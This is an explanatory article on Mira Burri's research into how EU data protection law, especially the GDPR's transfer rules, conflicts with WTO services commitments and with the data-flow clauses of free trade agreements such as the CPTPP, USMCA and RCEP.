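# Mira Burri on data protection and free data flows in trade law

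## Why do data protection and free data flows conflict in trade law?

Data protection law limits what companies and public bodies may do with information about identifiable people and, in many countries, where they may send it. Trade law commits states to keep their markets open to one another's suppliers, and suppliers of digital services can seldom work without moving their customers' data across borders. A state that has accepted both kinds of duty may be unable to fully meet either.

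Mira Burri, professor of international economic and internet law at the University of Lucerne in Switzerland, studies this conflict. She and her colleagues built TAPED, a dataset of treaty provisions on digital trade. By September 2026 it covered more than 467 trade agreements, coded for 130 items, according to Burri and Vasquez Callo-Müller's *TAPED*. From 2021 to 2026 she led the University of Lucerne's *Trade Law 4.0* project, funded by the European Research Council. The name alludes to the complaint that industry has reached version 4.0 while trade rules remain at 1.0.

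### Two bodies of law that grew up apart

Burri (2021) explains the conflict historically in *Interfacing Privacy and Trade*. Privacy law and trade law both took their modern form after the Second World War. Privacy law was meant to protect individuals against the state, and trade law was meant to secure peace by putting economic relations under rules. Diplomats wrote privacy into the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and later into the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, almost by accident according to the negotiating histories that Burri cites. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, the founding treaty on trade in goods, does not mention privacy. For decades this hardly mattered. Trade scholars often debated labour, health and the environment but seldom privacy, and privacy textbooks rarely covered trade.

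Computers, satellites and software made it easy to move information between countries. Burri writes that during the late 1970s and the 1980s, large multinational companies began to worry about barriers to those flows, some governments took up their concerns, and the trade-off between free movement of data and national jurisdiction became clear.

These barriers were mostly European. *Governing cross-border data flows* (Yakovleva, 2021) recounts that the German state of Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970 without any limit on exports, but that Austria, Norway, Sweden, Ireland and Finland soon put such limits into theirs. Legislators feared that companies would escape domestic privacy rules by processing data abroad. They also feared for sovereignty, because a country whose records were stored on foreign computers might come to depend on another state for its own information or have trouble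 administering justice. Privacy was therefore never the only motive for restricting data exports, which gives some historical support to trading partners who suspect that a privacy rule is protectionist.

Governments first looked for a compromise in non-binding principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly wealthy economies, issued guidelines in 1980 that recognised both the economic value of data flows and the risks to privacy. They contain eight principles:

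- limits on collection
- data quality
- a specified purpose
- limits on use
- security
- openness
- the individual's right to take part
- accountability

The OECD privacy guidelines allowed countries to restrict exports of personal data for legitimate reasons. Burri credits the guidelines with shaping every later national regime, but she calls them a bare minimum that allowed approaches as different as those of the EU and the United States. A 2013 revision added national privacy strategies and notification of security breaches but did not change the eight principles.

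The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which has 21 members, adopted a similar privacy framework in 2005 and later built a certification scheme on it, the Cross-Border Privacy Rules. A company writes privacy policies that match the framework, and an approved "accountability agent" checks them. The scheme sets a minimum standard but doesn't replace domestic law or require a country to change it, so a certified company must still follow any stricter rules that apply where its customers live. Eight APEC members had joined the scheme when Burri wrote.

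Europe also tried a binding instrument, the Council of Europe's Convention 108, which opened for signature in 1981. It barred its parties from blocking data flows to one another solely to protect privacy, except for certain categories of data where the other party's protection was not equivalent. Europe still allows data to move freely in return for comparable protection. But states were slow to join the convention, and Yakovleva counts only seven EU members that had ratified it by the end of 1989.

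### What a state promises when it opens a services market

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in force since 1995 as part of the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO), is the most important trade treaty for digital services. Each member chooses which markets to open, and lists in a schedule the sectors where it accepts obligations and any limits it retains, as the WTO explains in *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2013). The schedules distinguish four ways of supplying a service. In cross-border supply, the most relevant to data, the provider stays at home and delivers over a network. In the other three, the customer travels to the provider, the provider opens a local branch or subsidiary, or the provider sends people abroad.

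A member that lists a sector without limits makes two promises. "Market access" rules out six kinds of restriction, chiefly quotas on the number of suppliers or the volume of business. "National treatment" forbids the member to favour its own suppliers. Even a rule that is identical for everyone can breach this promise if it denies foreign companies an equal opportunity to compete. Members also owe most-favoured-nation treatment, even in sectors they have not listed. This means that a member must treat suppliers from every other WTO member as well as it treats suppliers from any other country, apart from exemptions that it registered when it joined.

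The EU made broad commitments on computer services under the GATS. Burri sets out the entry in her contribution to *Trade in Services* (2020), a special issue of Trade, Law and Development. It covers data processing and database services, among others, and contains no limits on cross-border supply, consumption abroad or local establishment. Nearly all WTO members made similar commitments, because the industry was young when they negotiated and there were few barriers to defend. Those commitments still apply even though the technology has changed. In a dispute over American restrictions on online gambling, the WTO's adjudicators confirmed that GATS commitments extend to services delivered electronically.

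The reach of members' trade commitments on services depends on how a service is classified, and members still use a list of twelve sectors and some 160 sub-sectors drawn up before the commercial internet. A social network might count as a computer service, which would leave a state almost no room to restrict foreign providers. It might equally count as an audiovisual service, the sector with the fewest commitments, where most states are free to discriminate against foreign providers. A company that rents out storage and processing power is easier to classify, because it fits well under computer services.

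### How the EU controls data exports

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, legally binding since 2009, protects private and family life in Article 7 and, separately, personal data in Article 8. Under Article 8, anyone who processes personal data must do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with the person's consent or on some other basis in law. People may see the data held about them and have it corrected, and an independent authority must supervise compliance. Burri regards the separation as deliberate. It gives the EU a positive duty to run an effective system of data protection, and that duty extends to the transmission of data.

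The EU's current data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It lets personal data move freely among EU countries under one high standard. It also binds companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Fines can reach 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

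The simplest legal basis for exporting personal data from the EU is an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that a foreign country protects personal data well enough. Data can then move there as freely as within the EU. The Commission examines the country's privacy laws, respect for the rule of law, courts, and rules on security and policing. Japan received the first such decision under the GDPR in 2019, after a 58-page assessment. By the time of Burri's article, the Commission had recognised twelve countries and territories, several of them small, such as Jersey and the Faroe Islands. The procedure is unilateral because the EU judges other countries' laws by its own standards.

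Where no adequacy decision exists, the exporter must provide "appropriate safeguards", and people must keep enforceable rights and legal remedies. Most companies use standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved model terms that bind the foreign recipient. A multinational group can instead adopt binding corporate rules for transfers among its own companies, and the GDPR also allows for approved codes of conduct and certification. Otherwise, the GDPR permits transfers only under narrow exceptions, for instance where the person has consented or a contract requires the transfer.

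A contract does not bind the recipient's government. In its 2020 *Schrems II* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a special arrangement for the United States. It upheld the standard clauses but made exporters responsible for checking whether the law of the destination undermines them. If it does, the exporter must add protections or stop the transfer. Burri calls the safeguards a second-best option that costs more and offers less certainty than an adequacy decision.

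A Spanish retailer might want a cloud company outside the EU, in a country without an adequacy decision, to run its payroll. Salaries, bank details and sick leave are personal data, so the retailer must sign the standard clauses, investigate the surveillance law of the company's home country, and perhaps encrypt the files. In guidance that Burri cites, the data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg advised exporters to the United States to encrypt their data and keep the key themselves. Encryption may suit a company that only stores files, but it is little help to one that has to read salaries to calculate tax. The retailer can avoid these steps by hiring a provider in Germany, or in Japan, which has an adequacy decision. The foreign company could build a data centre in the EU, but it would then lose much of the benefit of cross-border supply, which the EU's schedule promised without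 limits.

The complaint under trade law is that the GDPR changes the conditions of competition even though it doesn't mention the cloud company's nationality. Chen, in *Non-Discrimination Under the Most-Favoured-Nation Obligation and Adequacy Decisions*, argues that a country's adequacy status strongly affects how well its digital suppliers can compete for EU customers, which makes the better treatment of the Japanese provider a question of most-favoured-nation treatment. *Toward Compatibility of the EU Trade Policy with the General Data Protection Regulation* adds a possible breach of national treatment, because the EU arguably judges surveillance by foreign states more strictly than surveillance by its own members. If there were a breach, the EU would rely on the GATS exception for privacy measures.

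The EU cannot simply relax its data protection rules to satisfy its trading partners. According to Yakovleva, if the EU's services commitments were read to require free flows of personal data, that duty would contradict the GDPR and would probably also fail the Charter's test for limiting a fundamental right. The EU could then meet its trade obligations only by violating its constitution. She traces this rigidity to 2009, when the Charter became binding. Until then, European judges tended to treat fundamental rights as grounds for exceptions to market freedoms. They have since, in practice, ranked privacy and data protection above competing interests, although the Court's president, Koen Lenaerts, has denied that the Charter contains any such hierarchy.

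### The American contrast

Americans have tended to understand privacy as a form of liberty, above all freedom from the state. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, while the First Amendment's protection of speech often shields private companies that collect and use information. Burri describes the resulting law as fragmented. Congress has legislated for particular kinds of information or media, such as health records, video rentals and electronic communications. The Privacy Act of 1974 applies only to federal agencies. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that break their own privacy promises or neglect basic security, but no authority is responsible for data protection in general, and the statutes do not share a definition of personal data. Much of the rest is left to self-regulation. Burri doubts that the EU could find such a system adequate, and she considers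 even California's stronger consumer law different from the European model, though she acknowledges that some scholars think the two sides are converging.

American law has restricted some data exports since Burri wrote in 2021 that it placed no limits on them. In 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which barred data brokers from selling sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies under their control. This limit is meant to protect national security and depends on who the foreign buyer is, whereas the European rules are based on the rights of the person whose data it is, wherever the data goes.

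### Costs on both sides

The first half of Burri's diagnosis concerns trade. Governments used to control the internet mainly by keeping foreign content out. Now they increasingly try to keep data in through data localisation, which means legally requiring that data be stored or processed inside the country. Such measures burden foreign suppliers directly and also impose costs on the country that adopts them. Burri overstates the burden when she says that digital services, cloud computing and artificial intelligence are "impossible" under restrictions on cross-border flows. European law has restricted exports of personal data for decades, and foreign cloud companies have done business in Europe throughout. Her evidence supports a burden that varies with the rule, from some paperwork to the loss of a market. Saluste (2025), in *Cross-Border 'Data Adequacy' Frameworks under GATS Article VII*,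 points to another problem: national standards differ and are often opaque, which can hide discrimination.

The other half concerns privacy. Burri argues that large-scale data analysis has weakened the tools that data protection laws rely on, and anonymisation is the clearest case. A company strips names and other identifiers from a dataset and treats the rest as harmless, but a record of someone's movements becomes personal again once an analyst matches the place where the phone is kept each night with a list of addresses. Burri writes that user-generated data now rarely stays anonymous, because analysts can combine datasets and companies can keep them indefinitely. This also affects trade, because the GDPR's export rules apply only to personal data. The more information analysts can trace back to a person, the more of a company's traffic those rules will cover.

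Large datasets also weaken consent. Many privacy laws assume that people read what a company plans to do with their data and then agree to it, but much of the value of large datasets comes from uses that nobody had in mind when the data was collected. Data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect no more data than its purpose requires, conflicts with the commercial incentive to collect as much as possible, and phones, sensors and social networks keep increasing the amount available.

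In *Data Flows and Global Trade Law*, a book chapter also from 2021, Burri concedes that higher data protection may often amount to a trade barrier, but she argues that "one cannot disregard the legitimate desire of countries" to protect their citizens' rights. She thinks governments are highly unlikely to remove this tension by agreeing on one privacy standard, because the EU and American approaches rest on different ideas about the citizen, the state and the market.

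## Could the GDPR's transfer rules survive a WTO challenge?

If countries will not agree on one privacy standard, trade law has to allow for several. The GATS does so through Article XIV, a general exception that excuses a measure that would otherwise breach a member's commitments, provided the measure serves a listed aim, such as protecting privacy, and meets certain conditions. Burri asks whether Article XIV would excuse the GDPR if a WTO panel, the tribunal that hears a dispute first, found that it breached the EU's commitments on market access or national treatment.

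### The breach that Burri assumes

Both breaches are harder to prove than her assumption implies. *Trade and Privacy*, a 2016 study by Irion, Yakovleva and Bartl that consumer and digital rights groups commissioned, argues that a market access breach is unlikely because companies in countries without an adequacy decision can still receive data by other legal routes. Against a national treatment claim, the EU could first invoke Article V of the GATS, which lets members of an economic bloc treat one another better than outsiders. The EU can argue that its internal market in data depends on the GDPR's common standard.

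GATS Article V is not a defence to a most-favoured-nation complaint about adequacy decisions. Irion and colleagues consider such a complaint conceivable, though Burri's hypothetical leaves it out. Her analysis still applies, because Article XIV can excuse a breach of any GATS obligation.

The market access risk may also have grown since 2016. Yakovleva warns that the extra safeguards required after *Schrems II* could become strict enough to breach the EU's commitments on data processing and database services, which cannot operate without transfers. After the judgment, Berlin's data protection authority advised companies storing personal data in the United States to move it to Europe.

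### Which law do the transfer rules enforce?

Article XIV(c)(ii) of the GATS covers measures to secure compliance with laws that protect individuals' privacy in the processing of their personal data. The EU would have to show that its transfer rules are designed to secure compliance with such a law, that the law is itself consistent with the GATS, and that the rules are "necessary" for compliance.

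The EU therefore has to name a law other than the transfer rules, because otherwise it would be defending an alleged breach by pointing to the same breach. Irion and colleagues advise it to name the parts of data protection law that treat all suppliers alike, such as the rules on data quality, security, lawful grounds for processing and people's access to their own data. The transfer rules help enforce those duties by stopping companies from sending data abroad to escape them. Yakovleva and Irion note in *Toward Compatibility of the EU Trade Policy with the General Data Protection Regulation* that the EU's Court of Justice confirmed this purpose in its first *Schrems* judgment, in 2015.

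With that argument the EU should pass the first step, but this step is harder to pass than Burri suggests when she writes that members have wide latitude in choosing their aims. In *WTO General Exceptions*, a study for the American consumer group Public Citizen, Rangel (2022) counted the disputes in which governments had invoked these exceptions. The matching clause in the treaty on goods, which also concerns compliance with other laws, accounted for 35 per cent of the exceptions that tribunals analysed but 67 per cent of the failures at this first step.

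The EU could also argue that its rules protect public morals or public order, a defence that is available for data measures according to *International trade law and data ethics*. By Rangel's count, no government had failed the first step of a public morals defence under the goods treaty. The later steps would be the same, however, because this defence also requires the measure to be "necessary".

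Burri suggests that the privacy exception may be easier to satisfy than this, because she takes its standard to be "relating to" rather than "necessary". She writes that the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals tribunal, has called "relating to" the more flexible phrase. The treaty text does not support her reading, because Article XIV(c) requires the challenged measure to be "necessary" to secure compliance with certain laws, and uses "relating to" only to describe those laws.

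Her source for the remark is a footnote in *Korea–Beef*, a dispute over Korean rules for selling imported meat. There the WTO's Appellate Body contrasted a different exception, for measures "relating to" the conservation of natural resources, with the compliance exception for goods. The compliance exception has the same structure as the privacy exception, because it also covers measures "necessary to secure compliance" with laws "relating to" various subjects, and the Appellate Body applied the full necessity test to it. Rangel found that governments failed the "necessary" test more often than the "relating to" test, in 61 per cent of cases compared with 37.5 per cent.

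### Necessity

*Korea–Beef* is the main authority on what "necessary" means. Korea made shops choose between selling domestic and imported beef, and defended this as a way to stop butchers from passing off cheap foreign meat as Korean. The Appellate Body held that a necessary measure need not be indispensable but must be much closer to indispensable than to merely "making a contribution to" its aim. A tribunal weighs the importance of the interest, the measure's contribution to compliance, and its effect on trade. It also asks whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available, and Korea lost on this point because it used ordinary policing, record-keeping and fines against similar frauds involving other foods.

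The **importance** of the aim should favour the EU. WTO tribunals have described the protection of health as vital "in the highest degree" and the prevention of tax evasion as vital, and according to Yakovleva they have never called an aim unimportant. They are unlikely to start with privacy, which the GATS itself lists. But a high ranking would help the EU only a little. As Irion and colleagues point out, the tribunal would weigh how well the transfer rules secure compliance against how much they restrict trade, rather than weighing privacy itself against trade.

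The EU's evidence of **contribution** is weak. Burri, following Irion and colleagues, notes that many companies complied poorly with Safe Harbour, the first special arrangement for transfers to the United States. Yakovleva adds that data kept flowing to the United States after the Court of Justice struck the arrangement down in 2015. Its replacement, the Privacy Shield, lasted four years until *Schrems II*, and some companies kept using it after that judgment.

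This record shows a wide gap between the protection EU law requires and the protection it provides in practice. But it covers only one destination, for which the EU had made special arrangements, so it is little guide to how the ordinary rules work elsewhere. It also weakens the complainant's claim that the rules restrict trade, because if data kept flowing when nobody enforced them, they cannot have restricted trade very much.

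On **trade restriction**, the EU can say that it bans nothing outright, but its rules are still costly and partly duplicate other duties. A foreign company that serves people in the EU must often comply with the whole GDPR already, and Irion and colleagues expect a complainant to ask why the EU needs transfer rules as well. The EU's best answer is the concern behind *Schrems II*. Even if the foreign payroll provider follows every article of the GDPR, it may still have to hand over salary records to its country's intelligence service.

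The hardest part of the test concerns alternatives. Burri considers the GDPR excessively burdensome in many respects and doubts that the EU could prove there is no other way to protect privacy. Yakovleva and Irion name the approaches of Canada and some Asia-Pacific economies as candidates. Canada holds the exporting company responsible for data it sends abroad for processing. A complainant could also cite the Council of Europe's revised Convention 108. Its standard is close to the global average for privacy laws, yet meeting it does not guarantee a country an adequacy decision.

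An alternative counts only if it protects the interest to the same level, and WTO tribunals have been inconsistent about how to determine that level. In *US–Gambling*, a case about an American ban on online betting, the Appellate Body said an alternative must preserve the defending state's right to its "desired level of protection" without imposing prohibitive cost or substantial technical difficulty. In *Korea–Beef*, it inferred from the measure's design that Korea wanted to reduce fraud considerably rather than eliminate it, which made ordinary policing look sufficient.

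The outcome for the GDPR could depend on which approach a panel followed. The Court of Justice has said that EU law requires "effective and complete" protection of personal data. A company's promise to remain responsible falls short of that aim, because it cannot stop a foreign government from demanding the data. A panel that looked instead at what the transfer rules achieved in practice might conclude that Canada does about as well with less disruption to trade.

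Scholars also disagree about how to apply the test. Some think it calls for a full comparison of costs and benefits, while others think it depends on whether a less restrictive alternative exists. The second view is safer for the EU because it lets the state choose how much protection to seek. Yakovleva thinks the EU could fail even on that view. She mentions earlier authors who expected it to win, among them Gregory Shaffer in 2000, but they wrote before either *Schrems* judgment. Her caution is reasonable, although the EU has the stronger argument under the approach in *US–Gambling*.

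### Even-handed treatment

A measure that passes the necessity test must still satisfy the chapeau, the opening paragraph of Article XIV. Under the chapeau, as set out in the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, a state may not use the measure to discriminate arbitrarily, or without good reason, between countries in similar circumstances, or to hide a trade barrier behind another aim. For the GDPR, the question is how the EU has applied its transfer rules to different countries.

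A small inconsistency in legislation can be enough to fail this step. The United States failed it in *US–Gambling* because one of its statutes appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. Tribunals are more forgiving about inconsistent enforcement. In the same case, the Appellate Body said that isolated failures to prosecute prove little without evidence of the overall pattern of enforcement.

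The closest parallel to the EU's adequacy decisions is *Argentina–Financial Services*. Argentina imposed heavier taxes and other restrictions on dealings with countries it listed as uncooperative on tax information. Delimatsis and Hoekman (2018), in *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS*, recount that Argentina moved Panama to the cooperative list in 2014, although the two countries had no agreement to exchange information and were not negotiating one. The WTO panel held that six of Argentina's measures failed the chapeau because Argentina had applied them arbitrarily and unjustifiably.

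The case is a warning to the EU but a weak precedent. It concerned the part of Article XIV on fraud, as the blog post *WTO Panel Report on Argentine “Sanctions” Against Panama Tax Haven* (2015) explains, not the part on privacy. The Appellate Body later overturned the finding of discrimination on which the case rested, so Argentina no longer had a breach to excuse. Still, the panel's reasoning would apply to any state that sorts countries by a stated criterion and then does not follow it consistently.

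The EU may have treated the United States more favourably than other countries. It negotiated Safe Harbour and then the Privacy Shield with the United States, whose general law it did not consider adequate, and it adopted a third arrangement in 2023. Burri argues, as do Irion and colleagues, that the EU would struggle to satisfy the chapeau of GATS Article XIV if it had refused another country an adequacy assessment or talks on a similar scheme. To use this argument, the complainant would have to be a country in a comparable position that the EU had actually refused. This would then be the weakest part of the EU's defence, because no theory about the proper level of protection explains why the EU negotiated with one country and not the other.

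Another accusation of unequal treatment has lost force, namely that the EU judges foreign surveillance more strictly than surveillance by its own member states. In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court of Justice applied EU standards to national laws that make telecoms companies give data to security services. Yakovleva concludes that a national treatment claim based on this double standard would now fail, though EU standards still do not cover surveillance that member states carry out with their own equipment.

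The EU can fix much of this weakness without lowering its standards. Irion and colleagues recommend that the Commission adopt procedural rules for adequacy assessments and stop treating some countries better than others.

### The record of the exceptions

Rangel counts 48 attempts to use the exception up to February 2022, of which two succeeded. One defended an American import ban on shrimp caught in ways that endangered sea turtles, and the other defended American rules on tuna fishing and dolphins, which the Appellate Body upheld in 2018. Burri's statement in 2021 that only the shrimp ban had passed all the tests was therefore already out of date. Tribunals examined the exception in 40 of the 48 disputes. Nine defences failed because the measure did not fit a listed aim, seventeen because it was not closely enough connected to the aim, and twelve because it did not meet the conditions of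 the chapeau.

The two successes do little to help the EU's case, because both came under the natural resources exception, whose "relating to" test is easier to meet than the "necessary" test. The Appellate Body agreed that a European ban on asbestos met the "necessary" test for health measures, but it also found no breach that needed excusing. Rangel's employer campaigns against the present rules, and the count includes measures that were probably protectionist. Irion and colleagues treated the tally as only an indicator when it stood at one success in about 45 attempts.

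No panel had applied the privacy exception when Yakovleva wrote in 2021, and none appears to have done so since. Any prediction about the GDPR therefore relies on cases about other subjects, namely beef, gambling and taxes.

### What a ruling could change

Yakovleva's deeper objection to the necessity test is that it treats trade as the rule and privacy as an exception that the state must justify. Article 52 of the EU's Charter does the reverse by requiring any limit on data protection, even one needed to comply with a trade ruling, to be necessary and proportionate. According to Yakovleva and Irion, the EU's position is that it should decide how to protect fundamental rights, and trade adjudicators should not. This position explains why the EU rejects the test, but it is not a defence under the GATS, which the EU accepted with the test in it.

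A defeat would not change EU law automatically. The EU would have to amend the offending rule or face retaliation from the complainant. After losing a dispute over hormone-treated beef, it accepted retaliation and left its ban in place for more than twenty years.

A ruling might not become binding. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. So a party that loses before a panel can leave the case unresolved by appealing. The EU has agreed with other members, including China, Japan and Canada, to send appeals to arbitration instead, but the United States has not joined the agreement. An American challenge to the GDPR could therefore stall on appeal, even though a Chinese one could produce a binding result.

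Shaffer predicted in his 2000 article that panels would avoid weighing privacy against trade and would instead review how the EU assesses other countries' protections. Such a ruling would rest on the chapeau, and the Commission could comply by changing its procedures, without any change to the GDPR.

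## How do trade agreements balance data flows against privacy?

WTO members have not rewritten the GATS for the internet, so governments have put rules on data into free trade agreements instead. Burri counted 353 such agreements concluded between 2000 and 2020. Of these, 188 had provisions on digital trade and 91 on data protection. Only about 30 dealt with data flows, and many of those provisions were not binding.

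Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller report in *TAPED Codebook* (2025) that the total had reached 477 agreements by September 2025. Of these, 247 had provisions on digital trade and 149 had a dedicated chapter or equivalent section. For 2026 they give a less exact total of "more than 467". In both 2020 and 2025, slightly over half of all agreements covered digital trade.

These totals are a poor measure of how far an agreement limits its members. The codebook classifies "shall" as binding, and "shall endeavour", "should" and "recognise" as non-binding. The models Burri compares differ mostly in this kind of wording.

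### The American template

The United States wrote the first of these clauses. Its 2000 agreement with Jordan mentioned data flows in non-binding terms, and its 2007 agreement with South Korea was more specific but still not binding. Binding rules came with the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States negotiated with eleven other Pacific countries and withdrew from in 2017. The remaining members kept its data rules in the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP). The United States included similar rules in the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in 2020.

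Article 14.11 of the CPTPP requires each member to allow cross-border transfers of information, including personal information, when they are "for the conduct of the business" of a company the chapter covers. Burri notes that "for" may require some causal link between the transfer and the business, but she expects most data sent over the internet to qualify. Article 14.13 prohibits members from making data localisation a condition of doing business in their country. Articles 19.11 and 19.12 of the USMCA contain equivalent rules. Both chapters exclude government procurement, and the CPTPP has separate rules for financial companies.

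The duties to protect privacy are much looser. Article 14.8 of the CPTPP requires every member to have a legal framework that protects the personal information of people who use electronic commerce, but sets no minimum standard. A footnote lets a member comply with a comprehensive privacy law, laws for particular sectors, or laws that enforce companies' voluntary promises. The fragmented American system would therefore have complied without any change.

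Article 19.8 of the USMCA goes somewhat further. It refers to the APEC and OECD privacy principles and lists nine of its own, including collection limits, purpose specification and accountability. Burri suggests that this may exceed what American domestic law provides, and asks whether European influence explains it. But the parties only "recognize" these principles and "should" take the international guidelines into account. Under the codebook's test, this wording is not binding, unlike the commitment to free data flows.

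### The European alternative

The EU was slower to accept binding rules on data. Its 2018 agreement with Japan only committed the two sides to reconsider the subject within three years. In *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026), a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, Rangel, Vipra and Wallach attribute part of the delay to a disagreement inside the European Commission. The Commission's trade department favoured unrestricted data flows, which conflicted with the GDPR. In their 2016 study, Irion, Yakovleva and Bartl warned that WTO-style exceptions might not protect EU privacy law, and the study started a wider debate that drew in the European Parliament. In 2018 the Commission adopted model clauses for future agreements.

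The model has two articles, as Watanabe (2026) explains in *Possibility of CPTPP-EU Collaboration in Digital Trade*. One prohibits four specific acts that impede data transfers, such as requiring companies to store data locally, which is narrower than the American duty to allow transfers in general. The other calls the protection of personal data and privacy a fundamental right. It lets each party keep "the safeguards it deems appropriate", including rules on transfers, and adds that nothing in the agreement affects the protection those safeguards provide. New Zealand was the first partner to accept the full model, in an agreement concluded in 2022.

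The EU has not always obtained this wording. In the EU–UK agreement of 2020, on which Irion and Burri wrote a commentary, *Digital trade*, individuals have "a right" to data protection and privacy, not a fundamental right. The privacy exception also applies only if a party's law provides "instruments enabling transfers under conditions of general application". Burri wrote in 2021 that the UK agreement confirmed the EU's new approach. It does follow that approach in general, but the condition gives a complainant a ground for challenge that the original model does not.

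The same condition appears in the data deal that the EU and Japan announced in 2023, which also prohibits a party from requiring official approval before each transfer. Rangel and colleagues call this deal a retreat from the agreements with the UK and New Zealand, although the condition came from the UK agreement. They warn that Japan could use it to challenge the EU if the Commission ever withdrew Japan's adequacy decision. Such a challenge would probably fail as long as European companies could still use standard contractual clauses, a transfer instrument open to everyone.

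In 2025 the EU turned to agreements that cover only digital trade, beginning with Singapore and South Korea. EDRi (2025), a network of European digital rights groups, accepts that such agreements could support growth and cooperation between regulators if negotiators design them carefully, but objects that they create avoidable risks to people's rights.

### Leaving the decision to the state

The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) joins China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand with the countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Its data rules look similar to those of the CPTPP. Article 12.14 prohibits data localisation and Article 12.15 protects cross-border transfers. Both allow exceptions for measures that serve legitimate public policy, but a footnote lets the state adopting such a measure decide whether it is necessary.

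Burri calls this a self-judging mechanism that contradicts how WTO law assesses exceptions. A separate exception covers any measure that a state "considers necessary" for its essential security interests, and other members cannot dispute such measures. In her view, these provisions leave countries such as China and Vietnam free to control data flows "without further justification".

### One export ban under each model

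Suppose a country bars private clinics and their contractors from sending patients' records abroad, to keep the records from foreign companies and intelligence services. A foreign company that stores such records on servers in its own country loses its customers, and its government complains. The example uses private clinics because the CPTPP and USMCA chapters exclude information that a government holds or that others process on its behalf.

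The ban would conflict with the basic commitments in every model, so the result depends on the exceptions.

| Agreement | Who decides whether the ban is necessary? | What must the state show? |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | A dispute panel | A legitimate aim, no arbitrary discrimination or disguised trade restriction, and no greater limit on transfers than the aim requires |
| USMCA | A dispute panel | The same conditions, and that the ban does not disadvantage foreign suppliers solely because the data crosses a border |
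| EU–New Zealand | The state | That the ban protects personal data or privacy |
| EU–UK and EU–Japan | The state, within limits | That the ban protects personal data or privacy, and that the state's law offers general routes for transfers |
| RCEP | The state | A legitimate aim, and no arbitrary discrimination or disguised trade restriction |

The government would have little difficulty justifying the ban's aim under the CPTPP, which accepts any "legitimate public policy objective", while the GATS lists the purposes that can justify an exception. Burri thinks this broader wording gives governments more freedom but also invites abuse and makes results harder to predict. The dispute would be over the extent of the ban. As in a WTO necessity test, the complainant would propose less restrictive measures, such as encryption or a rule that lets records go only to countries with strong privacy laws.

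Rangel and colleagues discuss a milder health-data rule, which they attribute to Australia. It requires a copy to be kept at home and allows further copies only in places considered safe. They fear that a panel might reject even this rule by finding that a local copy alone, or APEC certification, would be enough. Requiring only a local copy is a poor alternative, because it does not protect the copy abroad. A rule of this kind would have a fair chance of being upheld, since it restricts transfers only where there is a risk. A total ban would be much harder to defend, because the state would have to explain why no foreign country was safe enough.

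A footnote to Article 19.11 makes the USMCA stricter still. A measure fails if it treats transfers differently "solely on the basis that they are cross-border" and thereby worsens the competitive position of foreign suppliers. Burri reads this as a link to the WTO necessity test. The footnote could be more damaging to an export ban than that test, because crossing a border is what triggers the ban. The state would have to persuade the panel that it was responding to something else, such as foreign surveillance or its own inability to enforce patients' rights abroad.

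If clinics could comply only by using domestic servers, the ban would also count as data localisation. The CPTPP allows the same public policy exception for data localisation. Article 19.12 of the USMCA has no exception of its own, so the state would have to rely on the GATS privacy exception, which the USMCA incorporates.

Under the EU–New Zealand agreement, the state would almost certainly win if it could show that the ban's real purpose was to protect privacy. Rangel and colleagues say that measures under this agreement must also avoid arbitrary discrimination, but the privacy clause they quote contains no such condition. The clause would not help a government whose real purpose was to bring business to its own data centres.

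The result is less certain under the EU–UK and EU–Japan wording. The GDPR easily satisfies that wording because it offers several ways to export data, but a total ban on exporting health records offers none for those records. The state could argue that its privacy law as a whole provides ways to export data, but the complainant would answer that they cannot be used for the records in dispute.

The ban would be safest under RCEP. Burri slightly overstates the point when she says that no further justification is needed, because the public policy exception still forbids arbitrary discrimination and disguised trade restrictions. This makes little practical difference, because RCEP's dispute settlement procedure does not apply to its electronic commerce chapter. The foreign company's government could complain but could not obtain a ruling.

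### Has trade trumped data protection?

Burri concluded in 2021 that the CPTPP and USMCA seem to prioritize economic rights, because they combine binding commitments to free data flows with weak privacy guarantees. She accepted that this may make economic sense and encourage innovation, but thought it might be unacceptable to the EU.

The wording of the treaties, particularly the USMCA, supports Burri's view. This does not necessarily mean that members have had to weaken their privacy laws. Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the UK all belong to the CPTPP and hold EU adequacy decisions, though Canada's covers only commercial organisations. Article 14.8 of the CPTPP sets a low minimum for privacy protection and leaves members free to exceed it. The priority Burri describes appears when a stricter law is challenged before a panel, because the state must then justify restricting transfers, whereas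 a state with a weak privacy law has little to defend. No panel has yet heard such a challenge under the CPTPP's data clauses.

Burri (2023) returned to the question in *Cross-Border Data Flows and Privacy in Global Trade Law*, which tests the conjecture that trade law has moved too fast and too deep, intruding on national privacy laws that develop much more slowly. *Regulatory Autonomy in Digital Trade Agreements* (2024) covers the broader subject of how much freedom such treaties leave governments to regulate. In *Human Rights Implications of Digital Trade Law* (2025), Burri looks beyond privacy, arguing that many economically driven provisions, and the changes they cause in domestic law, have serious implications for human rights.

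### The United States changes its position

When Burri published her 2021 article, the United States was the main advocate of binding commitments to free data flows. In October 2023 it withdrew support for its own proposal to put the USMCA's data rules into a WTO agreement on electronic commerce, which more than 90 countries were negotiating. Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative, said it would be "policy suicide" to set international rules on data before the United States had its own laws on privacy and security.

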